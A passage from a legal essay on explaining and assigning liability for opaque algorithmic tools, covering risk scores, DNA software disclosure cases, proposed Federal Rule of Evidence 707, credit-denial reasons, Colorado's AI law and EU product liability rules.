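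Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but complained that the court had repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. Her colleagues had refused to let Northpointe file a brief. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. A year later, researchers found that a formula with two inputs predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS.

### Teachers in Houston

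Houston's school district rated teachers with a program called EVAAS, which compared their pupils' growth in test results with the state average. A teacher could lose her job because of a poor score. SAS, the program's vendor, kept the equations and code secret from both the district and the teachers, and the district never had the scores audited.

A teacher who found an obvious mistake, such as a pupil listed in the wrong class, had trouble getting it corrected. The scores depended on one another, so the district would have had to pay for a new analysis of all its teachers, which might have changed other teachers' scores. The teachers' expert couldn't reproduce the scores even with more access than any individual teacher had.

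The teachers' union sued, and in May 2017 a federal magistrate judge, Stephen Smith, ruled that its claim about unfair procedure could go to trial because teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were right. The union lost its other claims, including one that the scores were too irrational to use at all. Smith did not require the company to disclose its trade secrets. If an agency's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, he wrote, "the proper remedy is to overturn the policy". The case settled that autumn, when the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

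The facts partly explain why the ruling differs from *Loomis*. A Houston teacher could lose her job largely because of a score, whereas a sentencing judge considers a whole file and hears from a lawyer. The rulings also have different legal weight. *Loomis* is a final judgment of a state's highest court, while Smith decided only that the teachers' case could go to trial, and his ruling does not bind other courts.

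Even so, Smith's approach seems better. Prison is a more serious loss than a job, and *Mathews* calls for more procedure when the loss is more serious. His remedy also avoids the supposed choice between a fair hearing and a company's property, because a government can keep its promise of secrecy by not using the score. The federal court that blocked Idaho's unexplained cuts to disability budgets took a similar view of secret formulas, and it was still enforcing the settlement in 2025.

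### What should the defence receive?

At a criminal trial, the defence can demand material from the prosecution before the jury hears the evidence. Disputes about software have mostly concerned source code, the instructions that programmers write. But code is only one of three things that a defence expert might need, and each can reveal a different fault. For a program that analyses DNA mixtures, they are:

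| Material | Question it answers | Fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Does the program do what its developer says? | It discards some of the data without telling the user |
| Test results | How often is it wrong on samples like this one? | It performs badly on mixtures from four people |
| Explanation of the result | What produced this particular number? | The analyst assumed three contributors when there were four |

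The fault in the first row occurred in FST, a DNA program belonging to New York City's laboratory. In a 2016 federal case in New York, Judge Valerie Caproni ordered the laboratory to give the defence the program's code. The defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, found that the program sometimes dropped data from its calculation. Users would not necessarily have known this, and published test results had not revealed it. However, reading every line of correct code would not show how often the program errs on degraded samples.

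*State v. Pickett* (2021) is the strongest American decision in favour of access to source code. Prosecutors in New Jersey accused Corey Pickett of murder and relied on TrueAllele, a rival of STRmix, to link him to DNA on a gun and a ski mask. The defence wanted to examine the code before a hearing on whether the program was reliable enough for trial. TrueAllele's developer, Mark Perlin, offered a supervised inspection at which the defence's expert could take only handwritten notes and anyone who leaked the code would owe $1 million. Perlin calculated that reading the program's roughly 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years.

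Perlin meant this as an argument against disclosure, but it also shows how little an expert could achieve in a supervised visit. The appeal court ordered the prosecution to provide the code and related development documents under a protective order forbidding the recipients to share them. The court thought it unfair to let the state depend on the program's reliability while the defence could consult only the people who had built it. Judges deciding such requests must consider whether expert evidence supports the request, how specific it is, how they can protect the company's property, and anything else particular to the case.

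New York's highest court was less favourable to the defendant in *People v. Wakefield* (2022). John Wakefield was serving a sentence for a murder in which TrueAllele had linked him to the scene. The court held that scientists generally accepted the program's method, even though its developer had taken part in many of the tests. Wakefield also argued that his constitutional right to confront the witnesses against him covered the code. The court disagreed because Perlin had testified and the defence had cross-examined him. It also found that Wakefield had not shown the trial judge a particular need for the code. Judge Jenny Rivera would have required disclosure before the reliability hearing, but voted to uphold the conviction because the other evidence was strong enough.

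The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because Pickett made a specific request for the code before the hearing, with expert support, while Wakefield was trying to undo a conviction. But a defendant seldom knows what the code will reveal, so a court that requires him to show a particular need may be asking him to describe the fault before he can look for it. Cross-examining a developer is a poor substitute for inspecting the code when the developer doesn't know about the mistake.

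In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), police used face recognition software to find a suspect, not to produce evidence for the jury. After an armed robbery in New Jersey, detectives sent an image from a security camera to the New York police, whose software suggested Francisco Arteaga. Two witnesses then picked him out of a set of photographs. His lawyers asked for the software's code and error rates, the original image, any edited versions, the other candidates the software had returned, and the analyst's qualifications. The trial judge refused, but the appeal court reversed that decision. It held that the defence needed such material to test the reliability of the identification and to suggest that somebody else had committed the robbery.

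The less technical items on that list may be the most valuable. Suppose the system had returned 50 faces, with Arteaga's ranked ninth, and an analyst had chosen him because of his haircut. Jurors could see the problem without understanding neural networks. The code would not reveal the analyst's choice, and a low average error rate would make the match look more reliable than it was.

The newest decisions have been more concerned with the people who work with the machine. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors violate the right to confrontation when an expert supports her opinion by telling the jury about an absent analyst's report, if the report counts as testimony. Lower courts have since disagreed about whether the expert may rely on such a report without mentioning it to the jury. According to Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*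 (2026), most appeared by May 2026 to think she may not, though the Supreme Court will probably have to decide. If that view prevails, a defendant may be able to insist that the analyst who decided how many people had contributed to a DNA sample explain that decision under questioning.

### Should judges develop the rules case by case?

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, welcomed this piecemeal approach in *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019). She expected judges to face disputes in which they should demand an explanation, and to develop a common law on the subject, a body of rules built from decisions in individual cases. A judge reviewing an agency's regulation might need an explanation of how the whole model works, while a defendant might need to know which facts would have changed his score. A legislature that set a single standard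 in advance could easily choose the wrong one or lock in the technology of the day.

Judges also have relevant experience. Although they are not engineers, they regularly decide whether an agency has given adequate reasons and whether an expert's method is sound. Deeks thought their rulings would influence developers too, because a company that hopes to sell software to courts has a reason to build in the kind of explanation judges accept.

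New Jersey is a good example of what she had in mind. The court in *Pickett* wrote a test for one kind of software, and two years later the court in *Arteaga* adapted its reasoning to another kind. But each state develops its own rules, so a defendant in New Jersey may be able to get TrueAllele's code when one in New York can't. The method also depends on someone challenging the software in court. Most American convictions follow guilty pleas, and a defendant who accepts a plea offer gives up the chance to question the software. A defendant who never learns that police used face recognition can't ask for the candidate list.

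Deeks's argument also assumes that judges will recognise a bad explanation. *Loomis* gives reason to doubt this, because the court admitted a score that, by Abrahamson's account, nobody in the courtroom could explain. Case-by-case rules seem to work best where the defence has an expert who can tell the judge what is missing, as it did in *Pickett*.

### Machine evidence without an expert

When an expert testifies about a program's output, Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires the party calling her to show that her testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and results from reliable methods that she has reliably applied. No rule clearly imposes similar requirements when a non-expert witness reports the output. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives the example of a police officer testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator. No evidence rule squarely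 prevents this testimony (abstract reprinted in Solum (2026), *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*), even though the officer could answer questions only about what he typed, not about whether ChatGPT's answer was reliable.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to the federal rules, tried to close this gap with a proposed Rule 707. The first version, published in August 2025, applied the four requirements of Rule 702 to "machine-generated" evidence that would count as expert testimony if it came from a human. Under this version, a party could no longer avoid the reliability test by presenting such evidence without an expert witness.

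The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reported in its May meeting papers that it had held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. Some commentators said there was no problem yet to solve. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, replied that parties were already offering AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026).

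Most commentators thought the term "machine-generated" too broad. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead (Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*). She also responded to the fear that Rule 707 would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without an expert, pointing out that "the status quo already allows this". Testimony in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) criticized the rule for making judges translate a standard written for human experts, and urged the committee to write one for machines. Furman's report points out that a separate standard would create a different problem, because the same output would face one test with an expert and another without.

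In May 2026 the committee rewrote the proposal. Under the new version, a party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate. The party would also have to give its opponent reasonable notice.

Under the draft note that accompanies the rule, if a system is a black box, meaning that nobody can explain how it reached its result, the judge should usually find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. The party can still show reliability without explaining the individual result by having an expert describe how developers trained the system and by proving, for example with validation studies, that it seldom makes mistakes.

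This is reasonable for software whose answers someone can check. A laboratory can mix DNA from three known people, run the program and see whether it identifies them. It works less well for predictions about people whom a court then detains, because nobody finds out whether they would have come back. The note also asks judges to look closely at the tests themselves:

- Do the training data represent the population in this case?
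- Did anyone test the system in similar circumstances?
- Does it keep records that let someone reproduce or audit the output?
- Have people independent of the developer evaluated it, and can the opponent get access to it?
- Has the opponent learned enough about how and why it works, by comparison with what a human expert would disclose?

A party that answered all five would supply most of what the defence wanted in *Pickett* and *Arteaga*, though not necessarily the source code. The note also suggests instructing the jury that machines make errors and that evidence is not reliable merely because a machine produced it. Like the Wisconsin warnings, this instruction would be the same in every case, but it would follow a judge's test of the evidence rather than replace it.

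The committee did not release the new version for public comment. In June 2026 it told the Standing Committee, which oversees all the federal rules, that it wanted to study the draft further with technology experts. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes the resulting symposium, scheduled for October, as a chance to decide whether a rule is necessary. The symposium's outcome remains unclear, and the committee did not publish its report on the previous autumn's meeting until December. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if the committee revives the rule, it can't take effect before mid-2029, according to the timetable in Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

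Rule 707 would not have helped Loomis and would not help our defendant. The Federal Rules of Evidence generally don't apply at sentencing or in bail decisions, and they don't govern state courts, which hear most criminal cases. The reliability test would therefore give more protection to a company sued over a contract in federal court than to a defendant kept in jail because of a risk score.

### Reasons for refusing credit

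Lenders have had to explain automated scores for decades. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and the regulation that implements it, a lender that turns down an applicant must give the specific principal reasons or say that the applicant may ask for them. "Too short a time in your present job" is specific enough, but a lender can't just say that the applicant did not reach the required score.

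This is a kind of feature attribution, and the choice of reference person matters here as well. The official commentary on the regulation lets a lender find the main reasons by comparing the applicant with people who only just passed, or with all applicants. Suppose a points system gives these results:

| | Applicant | Average of people who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
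| Income | 20 | 30 | 45 |
| Time in job | 5 | 20 | 22 |

Compared with applicants who barely passed, she falls furthest short on time in her job, by 15 points versus 10 for income. Compared with all applicants, she falls furthest short on income, by 25 points versus 17 for time in her job. Either comparison can be lawful. A lender that uses many factors might disclose only four because, according to the commentary, a longer list is unlikely to help.

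The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the regulation, said in guidance issued in 2022 and 2023 that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific and accurate reasons. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, but withdrawing guidance doesn't remove the duty, which comes from the statute and the regulation. Neither exempts a bank because its model is too complex for it to work out why someone was refused.

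That is a stronger rule than *Loomis* gives a person facing prison, although the reasons still need not reveal the formula.

### Colorado's new law

Colorado has extended the idea to other decisions. In 2024 it passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination, but on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement, SB 26-189. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the new law covers technology that "materially influences" consequential decisions about people and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It can therefore apply even when a human makes the final decision, as can Article 86 of the EU's AI Act.

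If an employer uses such a system and rejects an applicant on 10 January, it must describe the decision and the system's role to her in plain language by 9 February. It must also tell her how to ask for more information about the system and its data, and explain her rights to correct false information and seek human review (Brightmine, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The reviewer must have training and real authority to override the output. The employer must keep its records for at least three years (National Law Review), whereas the EU's AI Act sets a minimum of six months for a system's logs.

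The right to correct data could help her if the employer has confused her with someone else. As with Article 86, a description of the system's "role" might not explain her low rating. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the state's attorney general must adopt rules clarifying these notices by 1 January 2027. The rules could also require the notices to include the main factors.

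Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so an applicant can't sue under it if her explanation is late or useless. A violation counts as a deceptive trade practice, with a fine of up to $20,000. The attorney general could notice that an employer sends everyone the same paragraph, a pattern no single applicant would see. But a complaint to the state is a slow remedy for someone who needs an answer before the job goes to somebody else.

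The act fits courts poorly. It is part of Colorado's consumer protection law, and its definition of an adverse outcome, which begins with decisions that deny, terminate or reduce something, suits a refused job or benefit better than a criminal sentence. A defendant therefore cannot rely on it for an explanation of a risk score used by a judge. Whether the act covers legal services is less clear. The 2024 law expressly listed them among the decisions it covered, so it would have applied to a legal aid office that used software to turn clients away. Coverage under the replacement depends on its new definition of a consequential decision.

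The law may also take effect late. The AI company xAI sued Colorado over the 2024 version on 9 April 2026 (Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*). The Justice Department joined the suit, arguing that the state violated equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcome between groups while permitting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. Later that month, with the support of Colorado's attorney general, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung paused enforcement until the court could rule on xAI's request to block the law (Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026)).

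Polis signed the replacement less than three weeks later. It focuses on notices instead of preventing discrimination, so the Justice Department's argument applies to much less of it. A company could still object that the state is forcing it to speak, but American businesses already have to give reasons when they refuse credit.

An older and much shorter Idaho law goes further on risk scores in court. Since 2019, it has required the makers of pretrial risk assessment tools to open the data and documents behind them to public inspection and testing. A defendant may review all the calculations and data that produced his score, and nobody may use trade secrecy to block such a request in a criminal case. Our defendant could use the law to look for another man's missed hearing in his data and for the evidence behind the 60% estimate. Loomis could not have used it even in Idaho, because it covers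 pretrial release decisions and not sentencing.

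## Who is liable when an error cannot be explained?

Idaho's law would let our defendant see everything behind his score, but it would not entitle him to compensation for his three weeks in jail. To get compensation, he would ordinarily have to prove that somebody was at fault or supplied a defective product, and that the fault or defect caused him harm.

A man who was wrongly jailed can easily prove harm, because the jail has a record of his detention, but an opaque system can hide the evidence of fault and causation. Suppose the developer's system estimated his risk at 60% when it should have been 35%. He would have to show that the developer was careless, that its carelessness pushed the estimate over the threshold for a "high risk" label, and that the judge would have released him without that label. The evidence for the first two points is in the developer's files and model, and only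 the judge knows whether the third is true.

If the facts remain unclear, the claimant loses because he bears the burden of proof. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) calls this result harsh when people sense that the defendant must have made some mistake. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) expects opacity to remain one of the most serious obstacles to proving causation, partly because explanation methods are unstable and hard to understand.

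### Europe's new rules on defective products

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the Product Liability Directive, makes it easier for claimants to win without explaining the error. It covers products that reach the market or are first put into use from 9 December 2026. Earlier products remain covered by a 1985 directive unless someone substantially modifies them.

Liability is strict under the European Union's product liability directive, so a manufacturer pays for damage caused by a defect even if it was careful. Software is a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it online, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Information is not a product, according to the directive's preamble. A program that calculates risk scores therefore falls under the rules, but a points table printed on paper probably doesn't.

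A claimant who has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, which comes close to ordering an explanation.

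The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but in five situations the court must presume part of this:

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that it had to disclose | Defect |
| The claimant shows that the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to protect against the risk of the damage she suffered | Defect |
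| The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances | Defect |
| The product is defective, and the damage is of a kind that typically fits the defect | Causal link |
| Despite disclosure, the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving the defect or the link, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, and she shows that what she can't prove is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

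The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions. A company that refuses to disclose evidence doesn't automatically lose, because its refusal establishes only the defect, not the causal link.

The last row matters most for black boxes. Suppose a prison uses software to identify inmates at risk of suicide. The software rates a woman as low risk, the guards stop checking on her, and she kills herself. Her family learn that it gave the same rating to nine of the last twelve inmates who died this way, although the vendor had advertised that it identifies four out of five. If the vendor withholds its test results after the court orders disclosure, the court presumes a defect. If the vendor instead delivers 40,000 pages about a neural network that no expert can interpret, the family can argue that the nine missed cases make a defect likely. They don't have to explain how the network works, or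 even how its workings make their case harder to prove.

The vendor can't escape liability merely because nobody can explain the rating. It could still win by proving, for instance, that the guards had entered another inmate's answers, or that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. Member states may partly exclude the second defence.

### Is a wrongful detention covered?

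The prison case fits the directive because it covers death. The only other damage it covers is personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work; and the loss or corruption of data that isn't used professionally. It doesn't cover loss of liberty. Under its preamble, pure economic loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination don't trigger liability by themselves, which excludes a wrongly refused benefit and a score that is too high because of someone's ethnicity.

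Suppose a European counterpart of our defendant loses €1,500 in wages during his three weeks in jail. He develops diagnosed depression there, pays €1,200 for therapy, and loses another €4,000 because he is too ill to work. If the other conditions are met, he can claim the €5,200 that resulted from his illness, and perhaps compensation for his suffering if national law allows it. He can't claim the first €1,500, because it resulted from his detention rather than his illness. For the same reason, a man who spent the same three weeks in jail without becoming ill can't claim anything.

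Suppose the tool makes the opposite mistake, and a man it rated low risk kills someone after his release. Death is on the list, and a court assessing a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" must consider whether it failed to do so. The vendor therefore faces a greater risk of liability from scores that are too low than from scores that are too high. It could reduce that risk by raising everyone's score, but more people would stay in jail needlessly.

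Even the man with the depression would struggle to prove a defect. A defect is a lack of the safety that people are entitled to expect, not a lack of quality. Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025) note in *Explainability matters* that it is debatable whether a diagnostic program that overlooks a lesion is defective in this sense, and the same doubt applies to an inflated risk score. The county may hold the figures that would show the 60% estimate was wrong, but the directive's disclosure rule covers only evidence that the defendant has. Of the four faults that could have put him in jail, only the wrong estimate clearly lies in the software. The other three (another man's missed hearing, a threshold chosen by officials and an unread file) do not make it defective.

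The score also leads to detention only if a judge orders it. Under the directive, a third party's contributing mistake doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability, but the defect must still have been one of the causes of the damage. The claim fails if the judge would have detained the defendant anyway. The judge in *Loomis* later said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

### The directive that Europe dropped

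A second proposal, the European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022), would have covered more kinds of harm, since it dealt with fault-based claims for any damage that national law recognises. It could have applied to claims against the state, and it would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems even before a lawsuit began.

Under the European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive, courts would have presumed the link that is hardest to see, between the defendant's breach of a duty of care and the AI system's output. The claimant would still have had to prove the breach, that the duty was meant to prevent this kind of damage, and that the output caused the damage. It also had to be reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the output. For systems outside the high-risk category, the presumption would have applied only if proving that influence was excessively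 difficult. The Commission decided against reversing the whole burden of proof because it feared that higher liability risks would discourage innovation.

The proposal would still have done little for people whom a judge detains. It excluded cases where AI only advised a human who then made the decision, on the grounds that the damage can be traced to that human without much difficulty. That reasoning works when the human is a manager who can be sued, but judges are usually immune.

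The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, but left open whether to try another approach (EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025)). A committee of the European Parliament had called the proposal premature and unnecessary that May, according to the Parliament's history of the file, *AI liability directive*. The dispute continues. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules in an October debate, and a leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook.

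### Suing the judge or the state

American judges are immune from claims for damages over their judicial acts, even malicious ones, unless they had no jurisdiction at all. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the Supreme Court applied this rule to an Indiana judge who had approved, without a hearing, a mother's request to sterilise her 15-year-old daughter. The girl was told that she was having her appendix out. A claim against a judge over an unread hospital letter would therefore fail. The rule is meant to let judges decide cases without fear of being sued by the losing side. The defendant can still appeal and may be freed, but he won't receive damages through the appeal.

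The clerk's mistake hardly supports a stronger claim. In *Baker v. McCollan* (1979), Texas police jailed Linnie McCollan for several days because his brother had used his name. The Supreme Court found no violation of the Constitution, since the police had a valid warrant and the detention was short. Detaining someone for three weeks while ignoring his protests might violate it. But federal civil rights law makes a county liable only for its own policies and customs, and one clerk's mistake is neither. The 0.50 threshold is a policy, so it supports a better claim, but the defendant would have to show that it was unconstitutional and not just unwise.

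Article 5(5) of the European Convention on Human Rights gives anyone detained in breach of Article 5 an enforceable right to compensation, but a judge's mistake doesn't necessarily make a detention unlawful. English magistrates jailed Stephen Benham in 1991 for not paying a local tax, and a higher court later ruled that they had been wrong to do so. The European Court of Human Rights nevertheless held in 1996 that his 11 days in prison had been lawful, because the magistrates had made an error within their powers. A defendant would probably have to show a gross and obvious irregularity, and an inflated score that looks plausible would not be obvious.

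EU law also makes a member state pay compensation for judicial errors, but only if a court of last instance manifestly breaks EU law. A local judge's decision on detention won't normally qualify.

Two other European routes to compensation are more useful. Some countries, including Germany, compensate people for pretrial detention if a court later acquits them, without requiring proof of who made a mistake. An acquitted man therefore needs no explanation of his score, but the scheme does little for a guilty man who would have come to court if released. Data protection law fits the other man's missed hearing better. Under the GDPR, an organisation that unlawfully used inaccurate data must pay for the resulting harm, including distress, unless it proves that it was in no way responsible. A separate directive on criminal justice data covers police and criminal courts. It also provides for compensation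 but doesn't expressly shift the burden of proof.

### Suing the vendor in America

June Rodgers's son was murdered, allegedly by a man whom a New Jersey court had released a few days earlier. She sued the foundation behind the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) under the state's product liability law. In *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie* (2020), Judge Cheryl Krause wrote for a federal appeals court that the PSA is not a product because nobody distributes it commercially, which Rodgers had not contested, and because a formula is neither a tangible object nor anything like one. The court treated the PSA as information and recommendations, and noted that strict liability for spreading ideas would raise serious free speech concerns.

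The ruling isn't binding precedent, and its first reason wouldn't protect a company that sells its tool, as the maker of COMPAS does. The second reason could protect almost any scoring formula. Even without it, Rodgers would have faced the problem that a judge's decision came between the PSA and the death. The trial court had also found that she hadn't plausibly shown that the PSA caused the death, a question the appeals court left open. According to Arnold Ventures' *Federal Lawsuit Challenging New Jersey Bail Reform Dismissed* (2019), the trial judge observed that the PSA "merely informs a judge's decision".

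The PSA's points table is public, so a lack of explanation did not defeat Rodgers. An injured person can be left with nobody to sue even when a tool is completely transparent.

American law on liability may be changing. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) reports that in *Nazario v. ByteDance*, a New York trial court allowed product liability and negligence claims about an algorithm's design to proceed. It also notes that courts have no settled doctrine for AI tools used in legal research. A lawyer who signs a filing remains responsible for any precedent in it that a chatbot invented.

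### Should a missing explanation count against the vendor?

A legislature could help people like our defendant by requiring an explanation of every output, or by making whoever controls the system bear the consequences when there is none.

The second policy still works when nobody can explain the output, which is a large practical advantage. It also changes which records companies find worth keeping. Suppose a vendor expects ten claims of €20,000 each, and proper test records would cost €50,000. If claimants bear the burden of proof and win only one case in ten, the vendor pays €20,000 without records, so the records would cost more than they could save. If courts presume a defect and a causal link, the vendor could owe €200,000, and the records save money if they defeat at least three of the ten claims. A duty to explain does not create this incentive if nobody tests the explanations.

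But liability alone can make the people who use a system less careful. Wei and colleagues show this with a simple model of a doctor who receives advice from a black box and can't tell when it is wrong. If she rejects correct advice, she alone pays for the harm. If she follows wrong advice, she pays only a share *s*, because the manufacturer is liable too. With *p* as the probability that the advice is correct, following it is cheaper for her whenever

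p > s / (1 + s)

If a user would pay full damages for an error whether she followed the tool or overrode it, she minimises what she can expect to pay by following it only when its advice is right more than half the time. If she would pay only half the damages after following it, the advice has to be right more than a third of the time. If the manufacturer would pay all the damages in that case, she should follow any tool that is ever right. A judge pays no damages, but she may face more criticism for releasing someone against a tool's advice than for following it, which also tempts her to follow it. Wei and colleagues conclude that professionals need explanations so that they can check a system's output as they would check a colleague's. That is sensible for users who have some way of checking, such as a doctor with a scan, but a judge has no such way to check a 60% estimate.

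Shifting the burden of proof also helps only people who sue. Wei and colleagues cite a study that found just 547 product liability cases in 25 EU countries between 2000 and 2016, under the old directive. The new presumptions should raise that number, but few people will hire an expert to recover three weeks' wages. A company may also have to pay because it can't disprove a defect that never existed.

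The two policies can support each other. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) observes that when the burden of proof is lower, imperfect evidence such as a post-hoc explanation can carry more weight. A SHAP chart could never prove that a defect caused an output, but it might help show that this is likely.

How the law divides liability also affects how much explanation a claimant needs. In some discrimination cases, Colorado's new law divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault, as Nguyen and colleagues note, so somebody has to work out what each of them did wrong. They suggest a narrow exception to ordinary American rules for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. The victim could recover full compensation from any one of the responsible parties, and they would then have to settle their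 shares among themselves. The Product Liability Directive applies the same rule to manufacturers and others liable under it. This rule is fairer to a claimant who can't see inside the system, though it doesn't help if the only party with money is immune.

Shifting the burden of proof to the prosecution helps someone in jail most at the detention hearing, rather than in a lawsuit two years later. If the prosecution can't show where a score came from and how often such scores are right, the judge should decide without the score. The Houston ruling on teachers' scores lends some support to this approach, while the English presumption that computers work correctly does the opposite and leaves the defendant to bear the consequences of what nobody can explain. Excluding such scores would cost the state nothing in damages, and it would protect even a defendant who could never prove that he would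 have come to court.
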